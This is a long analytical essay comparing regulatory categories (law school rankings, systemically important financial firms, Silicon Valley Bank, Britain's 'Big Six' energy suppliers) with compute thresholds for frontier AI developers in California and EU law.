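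The comparison fails over who controls the definition. Psychiatrists revised their description of multiple personality as patients changed. A compute threshold works more like the definition of obesity, another of Hacking's examples, which the World Health Organization and other bodies set in 1998 at a body mass index above 30. People may diet or campaign against the label, but the number stays at 30 until an official body changes it. Similarly, developers can change how they train their models, but the threshold stays at 10^26. The loop is complete only if legislators notice the change and amend the law. Otherwise, the mismatch between the models and the definition goes uncorrected.

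Critics have questioned whether looping makes classes unstable. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, points out that feedback can also stabilise a class. In a critical examination of Hacking's arguments, Tsou (2025) describes how people diagnosed with depression may act according to the prevailing stereotype of it, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Companies might behave similarly. Once a law calls several developers "frontier", they may hire similar safety staff, copy each other's frameworks and grow more alike, which would make the category look natural.

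The theory of looping has a real weakness, because if looping can make a category either more or less accurate, almost any outcome will seem to confirm it. To be useful here, the theory needs a more specific prediction, such as that developers will move work from stages of training that the law counts to stages it doesn't. Even if they do, the law may not be the cause, since they might make the same change to save money or get a better model. The strongest evidence against looping would be that developers subject to a threshold train their models the same way as similar developers that are not.

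### Rankings and the single scale

American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks every year, are the best-documented case of organisations changing in response to a public measure. For a 2007 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school deans, administrators and professors about how they dealt with the rankings. They define "reactivity" as people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, and they identify two mechanisms behind it.

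One way a classification can change what it classifies is by becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two law schools may be almost equally good, but applicants with the best test scores go to the one ranked a few places higher. Its average score rises, which helps keep it ahead in the next ranking. Reputation surveys have a similar effect. The magazine that publishes the ranking asks academics and lawyers to rate schools, and those who know little about a school may rely on its previous rank.

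The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning differences of kind into differences of amount. Suppose a ranking gives equal weight to schools' entrance-test scores and graduates' employment. A school with 90 for tests and 50 for employment gets 70 overall, and so does a school with 50 and 90, so they rank equally despite their different strengths. A school that excels at teaching working parents in the evening gets no credit for it, because the formula doesn't measure it.

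Espeland and Sauder found in interviews that nearly every school broke its rank into components to see which ones it could most easily change. Schools set targets for test scores and grades, and some used formulas to decide which applicants would help them reach those targets. Some moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. The interviews are good evidence of how staff made decisions, but they can't show how much the rankings changed schools overall. A dean may also blame the rankings for an unpopular choice that the school would have made anyway.

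A compute threshold commensurates AI models in much the same way, by putting a chatbot, a system that designs proteins and a model trained to find software flaws on one scale, where they differ only in the number of operations. Developer D, the invented company whose modest model was the best on the market at hacking, resembles the school with the evening classes, because the scale doesn't measure its most important quality. If the comparison holds, officials and journalists who work with such a scale for long enough will start to treat larger models as more dangerous, even though the scale's defenders call it a crude proxy. This prediction would be wrong if regulators with a compute threshold still gave as much attention to small, specialised models as regulators without one.

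A ranking gives every school a reason to move up, wherever it stands, but reactivity to a threshold should be concentrated among companies near it, as it would be among banks close to a size limit. California's threshold makes no difference to a company choosing between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, but it matters a great deal to one choosing between 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26.

For a designation to be self-fulfilling, investors and job-seekers must also know about it. Applicants can read a ranking, but the EU's list of models does not appear to be public yet, and California has no list. If the names become public, a researcher could compare developers just above a threshold with developers of equally good models just below it. If the covered companies then attracted more money, staff and official attention, the label would probably be part of the reason. Finding no difference would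 mean that the designation had not been self-fulfilling.

### Companies that fit no category

Law schools all belong to a category that everyone recognises, but some companies don't fit the categories their audience uses. In *The categorical imperative*, Zuckerman (1999) asked what happens to these companies. Stock analysts, who advise investors on shares, tend to specialise by industry. Zuckerman treated them as critics and the companies as the products they review. If a company makes both chemicals and television programmes but only chemical analysts cover it, investors may be unsure what kind of company it is, and fewer will want its shares.

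Zuckerman compared the industries of American public companies with the specialities of the analysts who covered them from 1985 to 1994. He found that the more the specialists in a company's industries ignored it, the lower its share price was.

Later work has seriously weakened this result. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, repeated the analysis and failed to reproduce two of its three sets of results. Using data Zuckerman shared, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original study and to differences between analyst datasets. After testing a wide range of plausible assumptions and a later period, they concluded that the results were not robust. There is therefore no reliable figure for the size of the discount, and the theory needs other support.

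Even a well-established discount could have another explanation. Investors know less about a company that few analysts follow, and they may pay less for its shares because of that risk, whatever its category. Best, Hodges and Lin, in *Analyst Coverage And The Diversification Discount*, used analyst coverage to measure this information gap and found that the gap explained a large part, but not all, of the lower value of companies with several lines of business.

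Zuckerman's theory implies that outsiders will undervalue or overlook an AI developer that fits no recognised category, such as a company that makes major changes to other companies' models using little compute of its own. The theory would be wrong here if such companies raised money on the same terms as comparable "frontier" developers and regulators examined them just as closely.

But Zuckerman's mechanism gives less reason to expect AI developers to conform to a legal category than it gave for companies on the stock market. A company loses money when analysts ignore it, so it has a reason to become easier to classify, perhaps by selling its television business. An AI developer that regulators ignore avoids paperwork and possibly fines, so it has a reason to remain hard to classify, unless customers or investors insist on dealing with companies that the law covers.

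### Useful categories and discarded ones

Categories have limited power over the people they classify, who often fight them and sometimes win. Hacking's best-known example is homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical condition from the late nineteenth century until gay people took back control of how others classified them. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its list of disorders in 1973.

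Challenges to a classification also often succeed only in part. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating with the U.S. News ranking, and many others followed. The magazine changed its formula to give less weight to reputation, but continued to rank all of them from public data. South Africa repealed its law on racial registration in 1991, yet later governments went on using several of the same categories for a better purpose, to measure whether employers were undoing the effects of apartheid.

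AI developers have more influence over how they are classified than psychiatric patients or even law schools do. There are few of them, many are rich, and they employ lawyers and lobbyists who can deal directly with legislators. The opponents of SB 53, for example, won a much higher revenue threshold. Categories that these companies dislike may not last long, and a threshold that suits them could last a very long time, more because of their influence than because of habit or paperwork.

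The more difficult objection is that categories may survive because they work. Zuckerman moved toward this view in *The Categorical Imperative Revisited* (2017), where he describes categorisation as a generally useful way for people to sort and screen their options, and expects the pressure to conform to vary with what the audience wants. A regulator with a small staff also has to sort and screen. If a compute threshold lets it do so with little effort, we don't need urn models or looping effects to explain why the threshold is still there.

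The survival of the 10^26 threshold since 2023 can't settle whether it is sticky or merely useful, because either explanation would lead us to expect it. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations equally likely, and that a sticky threshold had a 95 per cent chance of surviving until now and a merely useful one had a 90 per cent chance. Learning that the threshold survived should raise their belief in stickiness only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

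It would be more informative to see what officials do once they have good evidence that a threshold no longer picks out the most capable models. If they valued it only for its usefulness, they should revise or replace it fairly soon, allowing for the time needed to pass a law. If they agree that it works badly but keep it because other states use it, or because their forms and staff depend on it, Pierson's or Bowker and Star's account becomes much more convincing. Even then, the threshold would pass the third test of stickiness only if the states could have switched together to something better.

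## What happened to the banks and insurers named systemically important?

American financial law offers a test of these theories because officials created a category for dangerous companies in 2010, and most of the companies placed in it have since left. A financial company is "systemically important" if its collapse would seriously harm other firms and, through them, the wider economy. In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. A day later, the government rescued AIG, an insurer that had taken huge risks in the financial markets. The bailout eventually reached $182 billion (Gelzinis, 2017, *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*). Neither company was an ordinary bank, and no regulator was responsible for assessing how either one's failure would affect everyone else.

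### Two routes into the category

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set stricter standards for any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards included rules on capital, ready cash and plans for an orderly bankruptcy. They applied automatically, so a company above the threshold could not avoid them by arguing that it was harmless.

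Size is a poorer guide to the risk posed by insurers and finance companies, because two of them with equal assets may run very different businesses. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) for these "nonbank" companies. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and most of its ten voting members run regulatory agencies. It can place a nonbank company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, if two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, find that the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The threat could arise because the company might fall into serious financial distress, or because of its size and activities alone.

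FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016), which concerns the lender GE Capital, describes three channels through which distress can spread. The company's lenders and trading partners may lose money they can't afford to lose. Its customers may depend on a service that nobody else can quickly provide. Or it may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets that other firms hold. As an invented example, suppose an insurer quickly sells $50 billion of corporate bonds and the price of such bonds falls by 2 per cent. Other firms holding $2 trillion of them would lose $40 billion, even if they had never dealt with the insurer.

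The EU's AI Act has the same combination of a numerical threshold and a power to designate companies that fall outside it, while California has only the threshold.

### Eight years at $50 billion

Within a few years, critics thought the $50 billion threshold for banks was too low. Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, suggested raising it to $100 billion in 2014, and Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also came to think it was a mistake. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets were immediately exempt from the stricter standards. The Federal Reserve could decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

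Congress raised the threshold fivefold because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. Matching the rise in consumer prices since 2010 would have taken the threshold only to about $58 billion, and matching the growth of the American economy, to just under $70 billion. Supporters of the change argued that a bank with $60 billion in assets, most of them ordinary loans, had little in common with the largest Wall Street banks.

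The $50 billion line arguably meets the first test of stickiness, since even one of the people who wrote it had stopped believing in it. There is much less evidence that using the line helped keep it in place. In Pierson's account, companies that benefit from a rule lobby to keep it, but the banks just above this line had strong reasons to lobby against it, and they did. The usual difficulty of getting a law through Congress is enough to explain most of the delay in changing it.

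### How four companies left the list

The Council designated four nonbank companies, and all four had left by October 2018.

| Company | Designated | Left | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Sold most of its business |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, final in January 2018 | Won in court |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, 6 to 3 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Unanimous Council vote |

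GE Capital, General Electric's financial arm, had been the largest issuer of commercial paper in the United States. Commercial paper is short-term debt that a company must keep renewing, so lenders can withdraw their funding within weeks. According to FSOC, GE Capital cut its commercial paper from $43 billion to $5 billion and sold about $272 billion in assets, including its US banks and all its US consumer lending. FSOC concluded that the company was now much less of a danger.

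This is how designation should work if the aim is to make companies safer, but it may not have been the only reason GE sold. GE gave four reasons, including good market prices and wanting to focus on its industrial businesses. It also cited the changed environment for large finance companies that depend on short-term borrowing, which may partly refer to regulation. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) drew a more modest lesson, that designation was reversible and need not be "a one-way ticket to perpetual systemic regulation".

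MetLife, a life insurer, sued instead of shrinking. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), a federal judge found that the Council had designated the company in a way that departed from definitions in its own 2012 guidance on how it would interpret the law. For example, the Council had promised in the guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. The judge also objected that the Council had deliberately left out the cost of designation to MetLife, according to FindKnowDo's *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"*. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under President Trump.

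AIG's exit was more contentious. As late as November 2016, the company told the Council that it was not contesting its designation. The following July, six months after the change of president, it asked the Council to rescind the designation. FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission* on AIG (2017) reports that the company had less debt, fewer derivatives and fewer assets than in 2013, and had sold an aircraft-leasing company and a mortgage insurer. But the Council also changed its analysis. In 2013 it had feared that a panic among policyholders would force AIG to sell assets quickly. In 2017 it reexamined how policyholders had behaved in the past and decided that forced sales would probably be smaller than it had thought.

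Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that the heads of three agencies voted against releasing AIG. FSOC minutes record that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recused himself, which left nine voting members. The six votes for release were exactly the two-thirds required. If his seat had counted toward the total, six votes would have been only 60 per cent, and AIG would have stayed on the list.

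Gelzinis argues that the Council made a mistake in releasing a $500 billion insurer, and one of the Council's own calculations gives this some support. Its model of forced sales ranked AIG 11th among large financial institutions for the effect of a shock to its equity, close to PNC and Capital One. On this measure, AIG was about as dangerous as these two banks, which had more than $250 billion in assets and so automatically remained subject to stricter standards even after Congress raised the asset threshold. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, voted to release AIG but wrote in her *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen on the Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision* (2017) that regulators had "acted sensibly" when they designated it.

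Prudential is the best evidence that regulators can remove a company from a discretionary list even if the company hasn't changed. Council staff recommended keeping it on the list in November 2014, according to FSOC minutes, and in December 2015 the Council voted not to remove it. In October 2018 the Council voted unanimously to remove it. FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission* on Prudential (2018) concedes that parts of the business had "not changed materially" since 2013. Prudential's liabilities on annuities, retirement plans and similar products for which customers bear much of the investment risk had grown to $307 billion, from $253 billion in 2012.

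Politics only partly explains Prudential's release, because the company had also reduced its borrowing relative to its size and held more assets that it could sell easily. Melvin Watt, a regulator appointed by President Obama, had voted against releasing AIG but voted to release Prudential. In his *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (Watt, 2018), he nevertheless complained that the Council had never examined whether Prudential's size and activities could be a threat even without financial distress. This was one of the two legal grounds for designation, and the Council had ignored it both when it put Prudential on the list and when it took the company off.

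### An empty list is hard to refill

The bank threshold lasted almost eight years, while the list of designated nonbank companies emptied in a little over five. The first period is how long a criterion was in force, and the second is how long particular companies were designated under one, so the comparison doesn't show that discretionary designation is less durable in every respect. The 2010 legal test for nonbank companies remains in force unchanged, although no company is currently designated under it.

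The Financial Stability Oversight Council's list of designated nonbank companies has also been empty for a long time. The Council last designated a company, MetLife, in December 2014, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the government's financial inspectors general (CIGFO), found that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. The Council explained that no company had been selected for designation. Other committees continued to watch for risks, and the auditors found no failure to carry out the law. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under detailed review.

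The guidance on how the Council uses its power has changed with the party in the White House. The 2019 version required the Council to address risky activities across the industry before singling out a company, and to weigh costs against benefits, according to RegReport's *Guidance 'transforms' non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). The Council removed these requirements in November 2023 and proposed to restore them in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under the proposal, a threat must be capable of inflicting "severe damage" on the economy, and the Council must estimate how likely the company is to get into financial trouble. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects the cost and likelihood tests to the MetLife ruling.

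Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and that supervision would cut the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent a year. The expected benefit is $500 million a year. If supervision costs $600 million a year, the Council can't designate the insurer under these tests, despite the size of the potential loss. But if the chance of failure without supervision were 0.6 per cent, the benefit would double to $1 billion and the insurer would qualify. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event to a tenth of a percentage point, so a company can always dispute the estimate.

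In July 2026 the Council was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Its 29 September meeting covered household finances, bank supervision and its own budget, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026), which does not mention the guidance.

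The Council designated no company in the 14 months between November 2023, when looser guidance made designation easier on paper, and the next change of president. Perhaps no company deserved it. But officials also have good reason not to start, because a designation takes a long time to prepare, invites a lawsuit and may not outlast the next election. The European Commission, which has put off rules on its own designation criteria, could end up in a similar position. If it set clear criteria, companies could hold it to them in court, as MetLife did with the Council's guidance, but without them the Commission would find it harder to explain why it had designated one company and not another.

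### Did being named signal a rescue?

Some economists worried that designation would help the companies it was supposed to restrain. Investors might assume that governments would never let a bank on the official list of systemically important banks fail, and so lend to it at lower interest rates. A bank that owes $500 billion would save $500 million a year if its rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points, so it might want to stay on the list.

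The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, created a natural test in November 2011 when it published its first list of global systemically important banks, chosen with the help of a score. Economists can examine the effect with an event study, which compares the movement of a share price after an announcement with the movement they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

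If a bank's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of an announcement, the shares' expected return is 1.2 per cent. If they rise by only 0.7 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.5 per cent, which suggests that investors thought the news was bad for the bank.

Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, applied this method to the 300 largest banks from 52 countries. Some of the 12 events they studied concerned the new rules and others the naming of banks, which let them measure the two effects separately. The rules reduced the value of the banks they covered. Being officially named partly offset this loss, apparently because investors saw some value in the label.

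Share prices can't show whether the named banks borrowed more cheaply, because a government may save a bank's lenders and let its shareholders lose everything. *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?*, by Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, therefore examines credit default swaps as well as shares. These swaps are a kind of insurance against a borrower's default that becomes cheaper when lenders feel safer. Naming a bank may also barely move prices if investors already knew that governments would hesitate to let it collapse, as most did with JPMorgan Chase.

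The banks' accounts give less support to the idea of a subsidy. After the list appeared, the named banks expanded more slowly than comparable banks and relied less on borrowed money, but they did not visibly cut lending. They could still borrow more cheaply than other banks, but designation did not change that advantage, so it apparently neither created nor removed the expectation of a rescue.

The American nonbank companies also acted as if the label's benefits did not outweigh the burden of the regulation that came with it. MetLife went to court to escape its designation, and Prudential contested its own. AIG is a partial exception, since it accepted designation in 2013 and did not ask for release until four years later.

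### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, four times the old threshold for banks and about $40 billion below the new one. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

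Two days later the government invoked a systemic risk exception to protect all the bank's deposits, including those too large for ordinary deposit insurance. Officials therefore treated the failure of a bank below the $250 billion line as a danger to the whole system. The bank was fragile because most of its depositors were uninsured, worked in the same industry and talked to one another, and the line did not account for these factors.

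That April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own performance, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers for failing to control their risks, and supervisors for underestimating the problems and doing too little about those they found. It also blamed the 2018 law, and the way the Federal Reserve had applied it, for lowering the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. The review said higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023) but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

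Some critics thought even this went too far. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but argues that the missing cause was inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises, not the 2018 reform. The law firm Davis Polk discusses a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023). In the firm's reading, the inspector general was harder on the supervisors than Barr had been, and blamed the lighter rules for weaker supervision only during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

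The critics are probably right about the final year. By then the bank was well above $100 billion and under closer supervision, and the Federal Reserve's review found 31 unfixed problems that supervisors had already raised. Since supervisors had not acted on those, they might not have acted on a few more. Stricter liquidity rules would have given the bank more cash, but hardly enough to survive long after losing a quarter of its deposits in one day.

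But the exception that Davis Polk mentions is important. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled, from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Under the old threshold, the stricter standards would have applied from about 2018, before this growth began. Under the new one, the bank made its most dangerous investments while it was moving from light to heavier supervision, and its supervisors were still getting to know it when interest rates rose. The threshold may have had more effect on how early supervisors looked closely at the bank than on which rules applied in 2023.

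California's AI law could produce a similar delay, because its revenue test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not be subject to the full duties until 2028, even if it released its most powerful model in early 2027.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bank assets, like training compute, are a measure of size used as a proxy for danger. Silicon Valley Bank is fairly comparable to Developer D, the hypothetical company with the hacking model, because size did not reveal the particular weakness that made the bank dangerous or the particular ability that made the developer dangerous.

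The comparison with AI developers is weaker on measurement. Outside accountants audit a bank's balance sheet, and the bank reports its assets to regulators every quarter, but developers still calculate their own training compute without outside verification. A dispute about an AI developer could therefore begin with whether the compute figure is accurate, whereas disputes about systemic importance are over how to interpret a known figure.

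Regulators also know far more about bank failures than about AI catastrophes. Economists have studied bank runs and financial contagion for decades, drawing on hundreds of failures, and the Council could check its assumptions about insurance customers against past behaviour. Even so, it reached opposite conclusions about Prudential within three years. An AI regulator has no comparable history, so its judgements about whether a model could cause a catastrophe will probably be at least as unstable, and companies will find them easier to challenge in court.

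GE Capital left the category by selling the assets that had put it there, and the Council had to review every designation at least once a year to see whether it was still justified. An AI developer can stop offering a model, but it can't reduce the number of operations already used to train it. On a natural reading of California's definition, a developer that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even after deleting the model. It could leave the higher tier if its revenue fell far enough, but it would need the legislature to change the definition to leave the category altogether.

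## What did the labels "Big Four" and "Big Six" do to British regulation?

No British law defined the labels "Big Six" and "Big Four", whereas American banks and insurers became "systemically important" by an official act. The Big Six were the companies that sold nearly all households their gas and electricity, and the Big Four are the accounting firms that audit most of the largest companies. Belonging to either group brought no duties in itself. But a label can still influence regulation if officials start treating the named companies as the whole market. Energy is the harsher test of this, because nearly 30 suppliers outside the Big Six failed within a year.

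### Who the Big Six were

Until the 1990s, British households could not choose their energy supplier. The "Big Six" energy companies were the former monopolies or had taken them over. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Energy market investigation* (2016) lists them as Centrica (which owns British Gas), EDF Energy, E.ON, RWE npower, SSE and Scottish Power. They supplied just under 90 per cent of households and generated about 70 per cent of the country's electricity, so the label described a concentrated market.

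"Big Six" became a term of abuse as energy bills increased. Between 2004 and 2014, household electricity prices rose about 75 per cent after inflation and gas prices about 125 per cent. In June 2014 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to investigate.

The CMA found that electricity bills had risen since 2009 mainly because of network costs and the cost of social and environmental schemes. The six firms made an average profit of 3.5 per cent on household sales before interest and tax, and the CMA found no evidence of excessive profits from generating electricity. But about 70 per cent of their customers were on standard variable tariffs, which brought in 11 per cent more per unit of electricity than other tariffs and 15 per cent more per unit of gas. The CMA's *Promoting Competition* (2016) put the total overpayment at £1.4 billion a year, or about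 £50 for each household with electricity.

The CMA calculated that figure in two ways. One compared the six firms' prices with those of two younger suppliers, Ovo and First Utility, and the other added an estimate of excess profits to an estimate of wasteful costs. Stephen Littlechild, Britain's first electricity regulator, objected in his *Submission to Energy and Climate Change Committee* (2016) that the calculations rested on "very hypothetical assumptions" and had kept changing during the investigation. The figure was still influential. Several people interviewed for Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), which Ofgem's board commissioned after the failures, said the figure had justified the focus on competition.

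### Exemptions for small suppliers

Ministers had begun helping the Big Six's rivals before the CMA started work. Two government schemes made suppliers pay for energy-saving measures in homes, but exempted those with fewer than 50,000 customers. In 2011 the UK government proposed raising that threshold to 250,000, because the schemes placed a disproportionate burden on small companies. In The Engineer's *Smaller energy suppliers to benefit from cut in red tape*, the energy minister, Charles Hendry, pointed out that more than 99 per cent of people bought their energy from "just six big companies". Two years later another energy minister, Michael Fallon, suggested raising the threshold of a newer scheme. According to Green Alliance (2013), he had also vowed to "light matches under the feet" of the Big Six.

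The rules were based on customer numbers and did not mention the Big Six, but the label, or at least the six companies' market share, was the reason for them.

These exemptions were valuable. ScottishPower's *Creating a level playing field* estimates that two later schemes cost the suppliers they covered about £36 a year for each customer who bought both gas and electricity from them, or 4.4 per cent of the cheapest such tariff. An exempt supplier with 240,000 of these customers would have saved about £8.7 million a year. ScottishPower was one of the six and wanted the exemptions changed, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. But even half that amount would matter in a business where the largest firms made a profit of 3.5 per cent.

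By 2017 only 12 of more than 60 suppliers had to take part in the schemes, according to *Levelling the playing field*, in which Centrica, another incumbent, argues against the exemption. The government later lowered the threshold for the Warm Home Discount, a rebate for poorer households, from 250,000 customers to 200,000 in 2019/20 and 150,000 in 2020/21, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Governments had thus raised a customer threshold and then lowered one within about a decade, which suggests that such thresholds can be changed even after companies benefit from them.

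### How to start an energy company with little money

It was also easy to get a licence. Oxera reports that Ofgem largely stopped asking applicants for business plans and financial statements in 2003. *The energy supplier market* (2022), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that until 2019 Ofgem did not examine applicants' finances in detail or require owners to commit their own money, and never formally refused an application. Ofgem called this a "low bar" approach. The number of household suppliers rose from 12 in December 2010 to a peak of 70 in mid-2018.

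Oxera identified two risky business models among the fast-growing newcomers. In the "growth" model, a supplier paid its running costs with customers' advance payments. Suppose a supplier held £100 from each of 100,000 customers and spent that £10 million. It could replace the money by signing up another 100,000 customers, each also paying £100 in advance. But it would then owe its customers £20 million worth of energy, and would have to keep growing to pay for it.

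In the "timing" model, a supplier entered the market when wholesale prices were low and promised customers a low price without buying enough energy in advance. Wholesale electricity usually cost between £32 and £61 per megawatt-hour from 2010 to 2020, but between £91 and £375 in the second half of 2021. A supplier that had based its tariff on a price of £60 and then had to pay £200 would have lost £140 on every megawatt-hour, or £420 a year on a household that used three megawatt-hours annually.

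Owners who had put in little of their own money could keep the profits if prices stayed low and walk away if prices rose. Oxera calls this a "free bet". It was free to the owners because Ofgem's rules spread much of the cost of a failure over all customers' bills.

### Twenty-nine failures

Between February and December 2021, the wholesale price of gas rose nearly sixfold. The National Audit Office counted 29 suppliers that failed between July 2021 and May 2022, which had served nearly four million households. Ofgem moved the customers of 28 of them to other companies. The government paid an administrator to run the largest, Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers. No customers lost their supply, which the auditors credited to Ofgem and the government.

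Ofgem estimated the cost, excluding Bulb, at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer. The auditors accepted that Ofgem could not have stopped the rise in wholesale prices from hurting consumers. But they concluded that its approach to licensing and monitoring had increased the risk and cost of failures, and that it had failed to imagine a long period of volatile prices.

Light licensing was only partly to blame for the £2.7 billion. By December 2021 Ofgem had approved claims of £1.8 billion from the companies that took on the failed suppliers' customers. About £1.7 billion of this covered the gap between what energy cost and what the companies could charge under the government's price cap, which had limited default tariffs since 2019. Oxera regarded part of this sum as a transfer, since the failed suppliers' customers had paid less than their energy cost and everyone made up the difference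 later. It classed only about £120 million as direct costs that different regulation could have avoided, though stricter rules would probably have reduced the larger sum too.

Customers had also gained from cheap tariffs in earlier years, though nobody has established by how much. If the CMA's disputed estimate that customers overpaid by £1.4 billion a year was right, the failures cost about as much as two years of the overpayment that competition was supposed to end. Encouraging new suppliers was therefore defensible, but it was much harder to justify letting them in without checking whether they could survive a bad winter.

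### Were the newcomers unwatched?

Oxera found that worries about the incumbents' dominance had contributed to Ofgem's light controls on newer suppliers. People inside Ofgem, as well as the incumbents, told Oxera that the regulator had at times discounted the incumbents' warnings, including warnings about whether suppliers could make a profit. The National Audit Office found that when Ofgem modelled how the price cap would affect suppliers' resilience, it looked primarily at the Big Six, even though it understood that small suppliers were more vulnerable to price shocks. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it tested a new rule only on the best-known "frontier" companies.

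Ofgem also did not collect basic data on the whole industry's financial resilience until March 2020, and did so then only because it feared that customers would stop paying their bills during the pandemic. This resembles Bowker and Star's point that a category affects what officials can learn.

But Ofgem knew more about the newcomers than this suggests. The dates in the table come from Oxera and the National Audit Office.

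| Date | What Ofgem did about suppliers' finances |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Began regular briefings on which suppliers were at risk |
| March 2018 | Reported that failed suppliers had managed risk poorly and relied on customers' advance payments |
| November 2018 | Proposed stricter tests for applicants and tighter rules for existing suppliers |
| July 2019 | Introduced the tests for applicants |
| October 2019 | Proposed that suppliers protect half of customers' advance payments |
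| June 2020 | Replaced that proposal with a general principle of financial responsibility |
| January 2021 | Introduced tighter rules for existing suppliers |

More than three years before the wave of failures, Ofgem had described some of the weaknesses that caused them. The claim that attention to the Big Six left newcomers unwatched is fairly accurate up to 2016. After early 2018, the greater problem was that Ofgem acted slowly and weakened its most useful proposal.

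Ofgem says it took the risk deliberately. Dermot Nolan, its former chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the board had chosen a "permissive" regime with the government's encouragement, according to Watt-Logic (2022), an energy consultancy's blog. Officials regarded occasional failures as normal in a competitive market and expected any company that failed to be small. Few had failed before 2017, and wholesale prices had been stable for a decade. In 2022 Ofgem's board accepted Oxera's recommendations.

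Ofgem relaxed its licensing checks in 2003, when there were hardly any newcomers and years before ministers talked of putting pressure on the Big Six, so hostility to those companies can't explain why entry was easy to begin with. It can help explain why Ofgem left the rules alone as the number of suppliers grew. The price shock then bankrupted weak companies. The price cap made their failures more expensive for other customers, though the National Audit Office thought many suppliers would have failed even without the cap.

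The label itself therefore explains little. Six companies with 90 per cent of a market would have worried a competition regulator whatever people called them, and Ofgem would probably still have welcomed rivals. The label may have done more harm later, when it no longer matched the market. The older companies' share fell below 80 per cent in 2017 and to about 60 per cent by December 2021. By then, a model covering only the Big Six left out many of the households a price shock would affect.

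### A label that outlived the six

By 2020, the six companies were no longer six household suppliers. SSE sold its household business to Ovo that January, and E.ON had taken over npower and was moving npower's customers to the E.ON brand. Yet in June 2022, City A.M.'s *Parliamentary body hammers Ofgem for £2.7bn clean-up bill* still referred to "the Big Six's dominance of the market".

One of Ofgem's rules had become outdated in the same way as the nickname. In 2009 Ofgem began to require large companies that both generated and sold energy to publish the profits of each business separately, so that outsiders could see whether one was subsidising the other. The rule covered companies with a generation licence and more than 250,000 customers. It did not name the Big Six, but Ofgem's *Financial Information Reporting* (2011) described the first set of results as coming from "the Big Six companies".

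By early 2024 the rule applied to only four companies, which Utility Week lists as Centrica, EDF, Scottish Power and SSE. SSE still had to publish its figures after selling its household customers to Ovo, but Ovo did not. Ofgem acknowledged in *Reviewing the Consolidated Segmental Statements* (2023) that the rule no longer gave a representative picture of profits. It had started to revise the rule in 2020 but stopped because of the energy crisis, so the figures were least complete during the crisis, when the public most needed them.

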